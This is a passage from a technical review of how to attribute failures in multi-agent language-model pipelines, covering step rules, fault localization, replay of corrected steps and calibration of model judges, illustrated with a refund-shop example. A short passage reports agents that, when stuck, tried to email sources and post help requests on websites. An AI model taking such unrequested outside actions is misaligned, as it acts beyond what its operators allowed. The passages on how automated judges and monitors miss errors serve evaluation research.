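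Human annotators agreed closely on this question, with a kappa of 0.929. AutoTriage reached 0.833 with GPT-5.2 Codex and full sandbox access. Some models gained less than others from running code. Weaker models blamed the task too often, inventing plausible defenses of the agent instead of looking for the cause. An operator who used such a model would discard real failures and underestimate how often each stage fails.

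Another version of *Verifying the Verifiers* covers 158 annotated cases from two benchmarks and finds that the share of defective tasks differs considerably between them. A team therefore has to measure the share of defective tasks in its own set.

Ruling out other causes before blaming the agent helps to avoid false blame. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), which tests agents in many languages, first determines whether the infrastructure stopped the run before the agent had produced anything to grade. This happened in 8.5 percent of all runs, which would have been counted as agent errors without this step. It then looks for defects in the translated task and faults in the check. It blames the agent only after ruling these out, and some cases remain inconclusive.

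*OmnilingualGAIA2* identifies faulty checks by comparing a failed run with a successful run of the same task in English. If the agent took the same correct action in both and the check rejected only one, the check is at fault. A shop could compare a failed refund with an earlier one that a person approved, if the two orders are similar enough.

Even a real failure may reflect the difficulty of one task. *ProbeAgent* (2026) first validates the checks and the reference solutions, then creates "sibling tasks" that keep the suspected trigger and change the subject, the data or the output format. If the planner forgets the discount on mugs, the shop could test it on discounted lamps and theater tickets. If the planner repeats the mistake, the shop has a reason to change the planner's instructions or model. Otherwise, the first failure may have been bad luck.

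### Rules for every step

Most agents don't produce programs, but an operator can still check many of their actions with executable rules. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop assistant that looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. The paper's diagnostic system, also called AgentRx, wrote a rule that counted the available options in the database's response and compared the count with the assistant's number. The two didn't match, so the system recorded the violation and the evidence.

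AgentRx writes some rules at the start from the descriptions of the agents' tools and from the company's policy, if there is one. At each step it adds rules that follow from the task and from what has happened so far. Every rule *C* has a condition *G* that determines whether it applies at step *k*:

result of *C* at step *k* = skipped if *G* = 0; otherwise satisfied or violated.

Ordinary code checks the rules about exact values, and a language model checks those that need interpretation. A judge then reads the run and the list of violations, and names the first error the agents didn't recover from. In run F of the mug example, a rule could require that the number of mugs in the calculation match the number returned in the order record. The rule would fail at the executor's step, where five mugs appear instead of three, without anyone needing to know that the right refund is $24.

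Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx with GPT-5 on 170 failed runs. The table shows how often the judge found the step that human annotators had marked.

| Collection | Failed runs | Judge alone | Judge with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ-bench) | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud service incidents (Flash) | 42 | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 44 | 32.6% | 34.1% |
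| Mixed runs from earlier benchmarks | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The list of violations helped a lot in two collections and hardly at all in the other two, Flash and Magentic-One. Flash runs have a median of three recorded steps, so the judge found most errors without help. The customer service tasks come with a written policy, which is a good source of rules, while Flash and Magentic-One have no such policy. Magentic-One's runs are also long, and annotators marked 295 errors in 44 runs, so a violation there is often real but not the one that caused the failure.

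In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned on the false assumption that it had downloaded a PDF file. AgentRx focused on a safety filter that blocked a request at step 51, long after the run had gone wrong. In a Flash run, a database query failed because of a connection problem, but most of the recorded violations concerned the choice of query and server, which suggested that the agent was at fault.

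Adding the rules raised the cost from about $0.05 to $0.18 per run in the cheaper version, which writes all of them at once. AgentRx doesn't need the reference answer, but it was tested only on failed runs, so the study doesn't show how often agents violate these rules in successful ones. An operator who wants to use rules to detect failures would have to measure that first, since a long run has many chances for a false alarm.

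### From passes and failures to blame

Handoff tests and step rules require a person or model to think of the right thing to check. Spectrum-based fault localization, a software debugging method, can work with only a pass or fail result for each run. A developer runs a program many times, records which parts were active in each run, and ranks the parts by how strongly their activity correlates with failure. For agents, the parts are actions such as "looks up the refund policy".

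A common measure is the Ochiai score:

score = failing runs with the action / √(all failing runs × all runs with the action).

Suppose the shop runs its pipeline ten times on the same order. Action A is taking the price from the product catalog, which doesn't show the discount. Action B is looking up the refund policy.

| Number of runs | Action A | Action B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | yes | fail |
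| 1 | yes | no | fail |
| 1 | yes | no | pass |
| 3 | no | yes | pass |
| 2 | no | no | pass |

A occurs in all four failing runs and in five runs altogether, so it scores 4 / √(4 × 5) = 0.89. B occurs in three of the failing runs and in six runs altogether, so it scores 3 / √(4 × 6) = 0.61. The method correctly ranks the catalog price (A) above the policy lookup (B).

Now suppose the test mislabels two of the ten runs. It passes the failed run that contains only A and fails one of the successful runs that contain only B. The test still records four failures, but A now scores 3 / √(4 × 5) = 0.67 and B scores 4 / √(4 × 6) = 0.82, so the blame moves to B, which is harmless.

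This takes bad luck, since either mistake alone would have left A ahead. If the test catches 80 percent of failures, has a false alarm rate of 10 percent and makes its mistakes independently, B overtakes A only about 7 percent of the time. Systematic mistakes are much worse. If an executor that has read the policy writes "24 dollars" instead of "24", and the test accepts only a bare number, all six runs with B fail, and B leads by 0.93 to 0.68 however often the shop repeats the experiment.

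The score can also distinguish between actions only if they vary between runs. Barrak's planner, executor and critic take part in every run, so treating each stage as one action gives all three the same score, 0.63 in this example. The operator has to record what each stage did instead. Even then, a high score indicates only a correlation with failure. If an agent apologized to the customer in the four failing runs and in no others, the apology would score 1, higher than the mistake that caused it.

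### FAMAS

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* applies this method to agents under the name FAMAS. After a failure, FAMAS runs the whole task another 20 times. A language model converts each log into a list of agents, their actions and the resulting states, and groups entries that mean the same thing despite different wording. FAMAS then scores every action in the original failed run:

*S* = α · *K* · (1 + β) · (1 + γ).

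*K* and the Ochiai score both combine the share of failing runs that contain the action with the share of runs containing the action that fail. Ochiai is the square root of their product, while *K* is their average, with a reduced weight for actions that an agent repeats within a run. β is the action's share of everything the agent did, and γ is the share of the agent's runs in which the action occurs. α rises when the action occurs more than once in the failed run.

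On the 184 failures of Who&When, FAMAS identified the right agent in 57.61 percent of cases and the right action in 29.35 percent. Replacing *S* with the plain Ochiai score lowered these figures to 54.35 and 21.74 percent. The next table compares how often FAMAS and GPT-4o found the right action.

| Method | Algorithm-generated runs | Hand-crafted runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judging step by step, with the answer | 25.51% | 7.02% | 19.68% |
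| FAMAS with the Ochiai score | 19.84% | 25.86% | 21.74% |
| FAMAS | 23.81% | 41.38% | 29.35% |

FAMAS's lead comes entirely from the hand-crafted runs. These are longer, so there are more actions to compare, and their agents often retry failed steps. The comparison also favors FAMAS because it ranks kinds of action, not individual steps. If an agent makes the same bad search at steps 3 and 21, FAMAS can treat both as one action, whereas GPT-4o had to name the right step.

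Repetition strongly affects the score. With the study's settings, the printed formula gives an α of 7.6 to an action that occurs twice in the failed run and 1 to an action that occurs once. Without the terms for repetition, FAMAS found the right action in 43 runs instead of 54. Part of its success therefore comes from detecting repeated actions, which an operator can see in the original trace without rerunning anything.

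The reruns make FAMAS slow. It took about 105 minutes per failure on average, and more than four hours for the hand-crafted runs. With five reruns instead of 20, it was somewhat less accurate, finding the right action in an average of 46 runs. The researchers also had to rebuild the agent teams from the benchmark's descriptions, so the reruns may not have behaved like the original systems. An operator who still has the original pipeline would avoid this problem.

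Each rerun also needs a pass or fail label. If every rerun fails, the method has no successful run for comparison, and some older formulas work poorly. The Tarantula formula, which depends heavily on successful runs, found the right action in only 2.17 percent of cases. An operator without a reference answer would have to label the 20 reruns with a test or another proxy, and *Who is Introducing the Failure?* doesn't measure how much accuracy FAMAS loses when some of those labels are wrong.

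## Changing a suspected step and running the pipeline again

FAMAS reruns a task without changing anything, so it can only find actions that tend to accompany failure. A replay tests whether one step caused the failure. The operator restores the pipeline to its state just before the suspected step, changes that step, runs the later stages, and checks whether the result improves. The decisive error is defined by a hypothetical correction, which a replay carries out.

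In run B of the mug example, the planner answers $24, the executor answers $30 and the critic approves $30. To test the executor, the operator replaces its $30 with $24 and runs the critic again. If the critic now approves $24, the executor's mistake affected the outcome. But replay needs the missing answer twice, first to choose $24 as the correction and then to judge whether the new ending is better than the old one. That may be why the judge that used replay on TraceElephant lost more step accuracy than any other method when researchers withheld the answer.

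A correction can also give the answer away. A critic that receives $24 may repeat it, whichever stage was at fault. A hint such as "check the order for a discount" gives away less, but it might fix the run at several different steps. *REFLECT* replays a suspected step with a patch written for it, then uses the result to revise the blame. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that *REFLECT* also tries placebo patches and patches at the wrong step. If those fix the run as often as the patch at the suspected step does, the replay is no evidence that the suspected step was at fault.

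### DoVer

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned to replay partly because they distrusted attribution labels. They reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the label doubtful in 14. Nine of those runs contained several attempts with different plans, each with a possible error of its own. GPT-5 agreed with 53 percent of the labels the researchers trusted and 7 percent of the doubtful ones.

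DoVer has a language model split the trace into attempts, starting a new one wherever the agents revise their plan. For each attempt, the model proposes an agent and step as the cause of the failure. It then writes a small edit, either to the plan or to an instruction that the orchestrator sends to another agent. DoVer loads the saved state from that point, inserts the edit and runs the agents from there three times.

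If at least two of the three reruns succeed, DoVer counts the blame as validated. If fewer succeed, it checks whether the agents carried out the edit in at least two reruns. The blame is partially validated if those reruns got clearly closer to the solution and refuted if they didn't. All other cases are inconclusive. The table gives the results for Magentic-One on three sets of tasks, most of which require searching the web.

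| Tasks | Edits tested | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive | Reruns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% | 17.6% |
| GAIA, tasks used in Who&When | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% | 17.6% |
| GAIA, other easy tasks | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% | 27.5% |

Inconclusive tests can still be useful because they can reveal missing tools. In one test, the edit told the web agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that. Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, after which DoVer's edits solved three cases that had been inconclusive. A refutation doesn't prove that the suspected step was sound, because some runs need more than one correction to succeed.

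*EDGE* (2026) uses two model judges. One checks whether the edit removed the suspected error, and the other compares the two continuations and labels the effect on later errors. An operator can then tell a failed edit from a wrong suspicion, to the extent that the judges are reliable.

DoVer needs no attribution labels, but it uses the reference answer throughout. The prompts for splitting the trace, assigning blame and writing the edit all include the answer, although the last forbids the model to reveal it. The benchmark's answers also determine which runs failed and which reruns succeeded. To measure progress on the GAIA tasks, a model derives up to five milestones from human-written solution steps, and GPT-5 decides which milestones each rerun reached. DoVer mentions a user's thumbs-down as a reason to debug a deployed system. That feedback would mark the original run as a failure, but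 it couldn't grade the reruns.

The study also doesn't report what happens when the system continues from the same point without an edit. This omission matters most for a second system, which failed on 214 of 2,400 mathematics problems. With DoVer's edits, 49 percent of its reruns succeeded. But the system had solved the other 91 percent of the problems on the first attempt, so some of its failures were probably lapses that another attempt would have fixed without an edit.

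### Luck and imperfect grading

Suppose the shop replays a failed refund from the suspected step, and the rerun succeeds 30 percent of the time without any change and 70 percent of the time with the right correction. DoVer's rule of two successes in three would then validate the right correction 78 percent of the time and an edit that does nothing 22 percent of the time.

Without the reference answer, a checker has to grade the reruns. If it accepts 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, it accepts

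0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41 percent

of the unchanged reruns and

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69 percent

of the corrected ones. The gap shrinks from 40 to 28 points, because the checker multiplies it by the difference between its two acceptance rates (0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7). The useless edit would now pass the two-in-three rule 37 percent of the time.

The operator can guard against this by running the unchanged version as often as the corrected one and comparing their success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each version needs roughly

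*n* = 7.85 · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

reruns. The corrections may be unreliable too. The last two rows of the next table assume that a model without the answer writes a new correction for every rerun and gets half of them right, while the wrong ones leave the success rate at 30 percent.

| Grading | Corrections | Unchanged reruns accepted | Corrected reruns accepted | Gap | Reruns per version |
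|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | all right | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 21 |
| Checker | all right | 41% | 69% | 28 points | 46 |
| Reference answer | half right | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 91 |
| Checker | half right | 41% | 55% | 14 points | 196 |

In the last row, testing a single suspected step takes almost 400 reruns, which few refunds justify. The shop could instead pool reruns from many failures in which it suspects the same stage. It would then learn about the stage, but not about any one customer's refund.

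More reruns don't help if the checker accepts wrong answers at different rates in the two versions. Suppose 30 percent of answers are correct with or without the correction, and the checker accepts 90 percent of those. The correction only makes the executor explain its answers more confidently, which raises the share of wrong answers the checker accepts from 20 to 50 percent. The checker then accepts 62 percent of the edited reruns and 41 percent of the unchanged ones. More reruns only make this false improvement of 21 points look more certain.

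### AgenTracer

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from Who&When's) uses replay to produce attribution labels in bulk. Its analyzer, DeepSeek-R1, receives a failed trace, any error messages and the reference solution. Starting with the first step, it proposes a small correction that shouldn't reveal the whole solution, and the pipeline continues from there. If the new run succeeds, that step is labeled the decisive error. If it fails, the analyzer moves on to the next step.

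The team also plants errors at random steps of successful runs, much as *Who&When Pro* does, and keeps the runs that then fail. Together, the two procedures produced about 2,500 labeled runs in coding, mathematics and general tasks. Both procedures include the reference answer in the analyzer's prompts and use it to grade the reruns, but neither requires people to label the faulty step.

Because the search reruns the pipeline only once per correction and stops at the first success, chance successes bias it toward blaming early steps. Suppose the error is at the fifth step, reruns succeed 30 percent of the time with or without changes to earlier steps, and correcting the fifth step raises the success rate to 70 percent. The search would stop too early 76 percent of the time and blame the right step only 17 percent of the time. If unchanged reruns succeeded 5 percent of the time instead, it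 would blame the right step 57 percent of the time. *AgenTracer* doesn't report how often unchanged reruns succeed.

The published prompt also differs from the algorithm. The algorithm presents the steps in order, while the prompt has the analyzer choose the mistaken step. A label made with this prompt would mark a step whose correction worked, but not necessarily the earliest such step.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the labels to assign blame by reading a trace, without any replay. Without the reference answer, it found the right step in 37.3 percent of the algorithm-generated Who&When runs and 20.7 percent of the hand-crafted ones. Claude Sonnet 4, without this training, reached 38.8 and 19.0 percent. The trained model had a clearer lead on new mathematics runs from the team's own collection (57.6 against 46.0 percent). The same procedure labeled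 both these runs and the training data, so the model may partly have learned patterns specific to that procedure.

### Repairing a planted fault

To test whether replay identifies the right step, researchers need to know where the fault is. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) build a benchmark, AgenticRAG-FP, from questions that take several searches, or hops, to answer. They plant a fault in the documents that one hop returned and let the agent continue from there. A content fault changes a single fact in otherwise relevant documents. If the final answer is wrong, they use several methods to try to identify the faulty hop.

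Two of the methods use replay. Starting with the first hop, they repair one hop at a time by repeating its search on clean documents, and they blame the first hop whose repair corrects the answer. One method keeps the other hops fixed and regenerates only the final answer, while the other lets the agent redo everything after the repaired hop. The table gives the share of content-fault failures in which each method identified the right hop.

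| Method | Fault at the first hop (91 failures) | Fault at the second hop (51 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the trace | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Repair, other hops frozen | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Repair, later hops regenerated | 0.92 | 0.14 |

Frozen repair's lead over the judge at the second hop is not statistically significant. The repair methods' high scores at the first hop are also weak evidence that they can locate errors, because both methods try that hop first.

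Regeneration probably does so badly at the second hop because it removes the fault by accident. The false fact exists only in the recorded run, not in the document collection. When the agent reruns everything after the first hop, its second search returns clean documents, the answer comes out right, and the method wrongly assigns the blame to the first hop. Rerunning from the same point without changing the first hop would probably also have produced the right answer, so comparing the two reruns would have exposed the mistake. Pothuru and colleagues leave that control for later work. AgenTracer's search could make the same mistake, since every rerun from an early step also reruns the faulty step, which may then succeed.

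Freezing has the opposite weakness. The answer can stay wrong even after the method repairs the right hop, because the later searches may already depend on the false fact. When the second hop had other faults, such as missing or irrelevant documents, frozen repair and the judge each identified the right hop in only 9 of 36 failures (25 percent).

In one example, the agent has to identify East Timor before it can look up the country's president. The planted fault replaces "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the second hop's documents. Frozen repair correctly blames the second hop, regeneration blames the first, and the judge blames the third.

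All these methods received the reference answer. The judge's prompt included it, and the repair methods used it to decide whether a repair had worked. Pothuru and colleagues therefore say the methods are benchmark instruments and are not deployable.

### Breaking runs that worked

*CAM* (Lyu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) works in the other direction, from success to failure. It studies pipelines in which agents write requirements, then a design, then code, and it divides the intermediate outputs into 12 kinds, such as the problem statement, the data structures and the choice of programming language. It takes a run that produced correct code and has a language model replace one of these outputs with a plausible but wrong version. If the new code fails its tests, CAM counts that output as important. It also tests combinations of up to five outputs.

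An output's score depends on how many others have to be wrong at the same time:

score of output *f* = (1 / number of problems) · Σ (1 / |*S*|)².

The sum covers every smallest combination *S* that contains *f* and breaks a run. An output gets 1 point if it breaks a run alone and ¼ point if it does so only together with another output.

Only 21 percent of the smallest failing combinations that included the choice of programming language consisted of that choice alone. The shop could also have a failure that requires a combination of errors if the discount appeared in both the planner's instructions and the order summary. An executor that compares the two might handle an error in either one but fail when both are wrong, and a replay that changed one output at a time would not reveal the problem.

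CAM needs no attribution labels, but it does need problems the pipeline has already solved and tests to grade every rerun. It ranks outputs by how much they matter to the pipeline in general, which can guide repairs but doesn't assign blame for a particular failure. When Lyu and colleagues improved the three top-ranked outputs by hand in a sample of failed runs, 73.6 percent of the runs passed. Improving three randomly chosen outputs fixed 27.8 percent, so part of the benefit came from the extra work or the second attempt rather than the ranking.

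The same study suggests that finding the flaw is harder than fixing it. In a sample of 100 failures, people traced 83 to a flawed intermediate output, and correcting that output by hand fixed 78 of them. GPT-4o, the most accurate of three models, correctly identified the responsible outputs in 41 percent of such cases.

### Restoring the state

A replay also assumes that the restored pipeline behaves like the one that failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states and continued each one using fixed rules instead of a language model. When tools failed 5 percent of the time, the restored version behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states. When they failed 20 percent of the time, it behaved differently in 20 of the 24.

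The saved data was identical byte for byte, but it left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Saving that position too removed every difference. Five copies of the same saved state had always matched, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. The differences never changed the final result in this test, because the rules retried failed calls until they worked. An agent that changes its plan after an error might reach a different result.

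When an outside provider hosts the model, it may be impossible to repeat a run exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent one such model the same requests with the same seed, and it reproduced none of the four answers they could compare. On a setup they controlled, all 34 calls came out the same. Operators who use hosted models therefore have to compare success rates over many reruns, which is another reason to include reruns in which nothing was changed.

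The pipeline also has to save its state before anyone knows a run will fail. Ma and colleagues couldn't replay the published Who&When logs, which contain only the agents' messages, so they collected new failures with a saved state after every step. Adding state saving to their second system took one engineer a few days and about a thousand lines of code.

### Actions that cannot be undone

An error may have changed more than the trace. If the executor has already paid the customer $30, changing its message to $24 makes the message disagree with the payment database. The critic may then react to that contradiction, and the replay no longer tests the original mistake. To measure the whole effect of the error, the replay has to start before the payment, with the database restored to its state at that point.

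The code an agent starts from can greatly affect its success rate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite the ChainSWE experiment, in which coding agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when each task started from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5 percent when they inherited the code left by earlier fixes.

Restoring a saved state can't undo some actions. In the Who&When runs that Ma and colleagues reviewed, agents that got stuck tried to email a source, start a live chat and post a request for help on a website. A replay could repeat these attempts, so 46 reruns might send 46 emails. For refunds, the shop can use a test copy of the payment system. Without one, the operator can stop each rerun just before the payment and have the checker judge the proposed amount.

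*CausalFlow* (2026) changes single steps, reruns the steps that follow and keeps the smallest repair that works. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it predicts the rest of the run when those steps can't be executed. This avoids the side effects of rerunning them, but the predicted ending is another model's judgment, not an experimental result.

### Paying for the reruns

The repairs in AgenticRAG-FP are a form of replay that uses few tokens, because each hop gets a single attempt. For content faults at the second hop, the judge used about 4,000 tokens per correct verdict, frozen repair about 5,800 and regeneration about 29,400. CAM allows up to 100 runs per problem and used about 25 million tokens for each combination of model and dataset, but a team does this once and can then use its ranking for later failures.

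*DAAF* (2026) also does its reruns in advance. It tests changes to the editable parts of an agent system, trains a predictor on their effects, and uses the predictor to diagnose new failures without a replay. On held-out telecom tasks, the resulting repairs fixed 62.65 percent of failures and broke 3.23 percent of the tasks that had worked. Because the reruns happen during development, a team can grade them against known answers. But the team may have to repeat them whenever it replaces a model, since Liao and Liang found that the best correction depends on which model continues the run.

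## Setting up and calibrating blame assignment without labels

Replaying most live failures costs too much, and each replay still requires a correction and a way to grade the new outcome. An operator without reference answers therefore has to assign blame mostly from saved traces, automatic checks and a modest number of human labels.

### The procedure

The pipeline must first save each stage's inputs and outputs, along with tool results, error messages from the surrounding software, and model and prompt versions. The inputs are especially important because, in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, removing them reduced the judge's step accuracy more than removing the reference answer did.

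The operator then chooses a check for each handoff according to what can be verified there. The check should ask whether the stage made a new mistake given the input it received. Otherwise, an executor that faithfully follows a bad plan gets the blame for it. The refund shop might choose these checks:

| Handoff | Cheap check | Check for the cases that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's request to planner | A program looks for the discount and the number of returned items in the plan | A verifier from another developer reads the order and the refund policy |
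| Planner to executor | A rule compares the prices and quantities in the calculation with the order record | The same verifier reads the plan and the calculation |
| Executor to critic | A program tests whether the critic changed the amount | A verifier with access to the payment database judges the change |

Cheap checks run before expensive ones. Jarmak recommends sending each kind of problem to the simplest mechanism that can detect it, and having each layer pass on the evidence the next one needs. For example, if the critic repeated the executor's refund amount, it added no new error to the refund, so the expensive verifier doesn't have to run. An operator can also arrange language-model judges this way. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) cites Trust-or-Escalate, a method that passes a case from a cheap judge to a more expensive one when the cheap judge's confidence is too low.

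If either layer can raise a flag, however, their false alarms add up. Independent false alarm rates of 1 and 5 percent give a combined rate of nearly 6 percent, so the operator has to measure the rate for the whole sequence as well as for each layer.

A check must also be able to return "unknown", for example when the order record is missing or the refund policy is ambiguous. Forcing a verdict would assign or rule out blame without enough evidence. The simplest way to handle "unknown" in the statistics is to count it as "not flagged", both in live runs and in the labeled sample. This lowers the measured sensitivity but doesn't bias the corrected error rate, as long as the check is equally likely to return "unknown" in both.

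Finally, people label a random sample of runs, which must include runs that no check flagged. They judge each stage's output against its recorded input, without seeing the checks' results, which might sway them.

### What the sample reveals

Suppose a check flags 1,000 of 10,000 plans. People examine 200 of the flagged plans and find errors in 120, then examine 200 of the others and find errors in 4. Each flagged plan in the sample stands for 5 plans, and each unflagged one for 45:

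| | Wrong plans | Right plans |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 × 5 = 600 | 80 × 5 = 400 |
| Not flagged | 4 × 45 = 180 | 196 × 45 = 8,820 |

The check's sensitivity is 600 / 780, or 77 percent, and its false alarm rate is 400 / 9,220, or 4.3 percent. Without the weights, these figures would be 97 and 29 percent. If people had examined only flagged plans, the operator would know that 40 percent of the flags were false but nothing about the errors the check missed.

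Those missed errors are also the main source of uncertainty. Finding 4 errors in 200 unflagged plans is compatible with a true rate of about 0.6 to 5 percent, so the sensitivity could be between 57 and 92 percent.

A simple random sample needs no weights, but it may contain very few errors. In an example from Jarmak, 20 of 1,000 outputs are defective, so a random sample of 100 would contain about two defects. Missing one of them would lower the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

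### How many labels are enough

The false alarm rate is easier to estimate because right outputs are common. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for complications they haven't seen yet. If a complication hasn't occurred in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. The same rule works for false alarms because, if the false alarm rate is *f*, the chance of seeing none in *n* right steps is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *f* is about 3/*n*.

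Zero false alarms in 300 correct steps suggests a false alarm rate below about 1 percent. Step-by-step judging needed a rate that low to reliably find an error at step 15. A single false alarm among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 percent. The steps should also come from many runs, because false alarms can cluster in a single run.

The rule is less reassuring for missed errors. If people find nothing wrong in 300 unflagged refunds, up to 1 percent of all unflagged refunds could still be wrong, which is 100 missed errors in every 10,000.

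For the corrected error rate of a stage, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty. Let *q* be the share of *n* live outputs that the check flags, *s* its sensitivity, *f* its false alarm rate and *e* the corrected error rate. If the labeled sample contains *m*₁ wrong and *m*₂ right outputs, the variance of *e* is approximately

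[ *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *e*² · *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *e*)² · *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₂ ] / (*s* − *f*)².

Running the check on more outputs shrinks only the first term, and the other two shrink only with more labels. When errors are rare, the last term is usually the largest, so it helps to label many right outputs. For a stage that is wrong 10 percent of the time and a check with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, the best mix is about seven right outputs for every wrong one, close to the nine expected in a random sample. Lee and colleagues suggest first labeling a small pilot sample, for instance ten outputs of each kind, and using it to choose the mix.

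*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting the gap between *s* and *f* with a confidence interval, and measuring it separately for each model in a comparison, because the result is so uncertain when *s* and *f* are close. If the gaps clearly differ between models, the comparison can't rely on one shared set of error rates. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

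### Stage rates and single verdicts

A stage's corrected error rate is more trustworthy than any single verdict, because the correction works only on averages. Whether a person should sign off on a verdict therefore depends on how it will be used. An automatic verdict is good enough to decide which trace a developer opens first. A person should sign off before a verdict changes a customer's refund or becomes a training label, and whenever the checks contradict each other. Rejecting the verdict must also stop the action that depends on it. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, in which an action can go ahead even after a person rejects it.

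A ranked list of suspect steps can shorten the person's work. SOAP, the method that looks for unusual steps among failed runs, included the step with the error in its top three in 75 percent of the algorithm-generated Who&When runs. On the much longer hand-crafted runs, its top five included that step 51 percent of the time, so a person who read only those five would miss the error in about half of the runs.

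### Estimating error rates from agreement alone

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate error rates without labels. It was developed for patient records, where several observers may note different answers and nobody knows the true one. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, then alternates between two steps described in the documentation of Toloka, a data-labeling company. One step estimates the probability of each true answer from the observers' responses and error rates, with reliable observers gaining influence as the estimates settle. The other estimates the error rates from those probabilities.

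Three raters can be enough if their errors are independent. When three raters each pass or flag an output, there are eight possible patterns. Their frequencies add up to 1, so only seven are independent. This matches the number of unknowns, which are the share of wrong outputs, three sensitivities and three false alarm rates.

A simpler case shows how agreement reveals accuracy. Suppose each rater is right equally often on right and wrong outputs. Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ be the raters' accuracies, and *A*₁₂ the share of outputs on which raters 1 and 2 agree. Then 2*A*₁₂ − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1), and likewise for the other pairs, which gives

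(2*a*₁ − 1)² = (2*A*₁₂ − 1)(2*A*₁₃ − 1) / (2*A*₂₃ − 1).

If the pairs agree on 74, 66 and 62 percent of outputs, the right side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the first rater is right 90 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 and 70 percent for the other two.

Accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 percent would produce the same agreement, so agreement alone can't show which solution is the true one. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to language-model judges, chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote. It also measures the uncertainty of each item's estimated answer, which an operator could use to decide when to return "unknown".

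Pipeline stages are bad raters here because they see each other's answers. Suppose the planner, executor and critic are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions. The executor ignores the planner, but the critic nearly always repeats the executor's answer, so those two agree 95 percent of the time. The planner agrees with each of them 68 percent of the time. The formula then gives the executor and critic an accuracy of 97 percent and the planner 69 percent. The critic's copying raises the estimates for itself and the executor and lowers the estimate for the planner.

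Separate judges that never see each other's verdicts are better, but their errors aren't independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the average correlation between the errors of *k* judges is φ, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.2. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine were wrong, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 percent of the time.

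Across Kohli's datasets, the panels were 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges would have been. Dawid and Skene's method and weighted voting recovered at most 11 percent of this shortfall, even with access to the correct answers. Each correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, some of whom disagreed, so some of the judges' shared errors may be defensible readings. But the panels also had about two effective votes on a different task, where they chose the better of two responses.

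Dawid and Skene's method sorts outputs into classes, but the quality of some outputs, such as written plans, varies by degree. *AGORA* (2026) shows that when quality is continuous, part of the method's error remains no matter how many outputs the judges rate.

Newer methods such as CARE model the correlations between judges, and Kohli reports that CARE reduces the error of the combined verdict by up to 25 percent. A few labels also help. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* finds that an operator with a fixed number of labels usually does better using them to calibrate all the judges than to pick the most accurate ones. Kohli also cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

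### Learning from past runs

An operator has many past traces, and several methods learn from them without anyone marking the faulty steps.

OAT, the method introduced in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trains only on successful runs. A language model turns each step into a vector *h*ₜ, and a small neural network learns how these vectors typically change over a successful run. In a failed run, the network predicts a vector *ĥ*ₜ for each step, and the step's score is the squared distance

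*e*ₜ = ‖*h*ₜ − *ĥ*ₜ‖².

OAT flags a step if its score is higher than 80 percent of the scores in successful runs held back from training. It therefore flags about one in five normal steps. If these flags were independent, 79 percent of successful seven-step runs would contain at least one, so the method can't also detect which runs failed.

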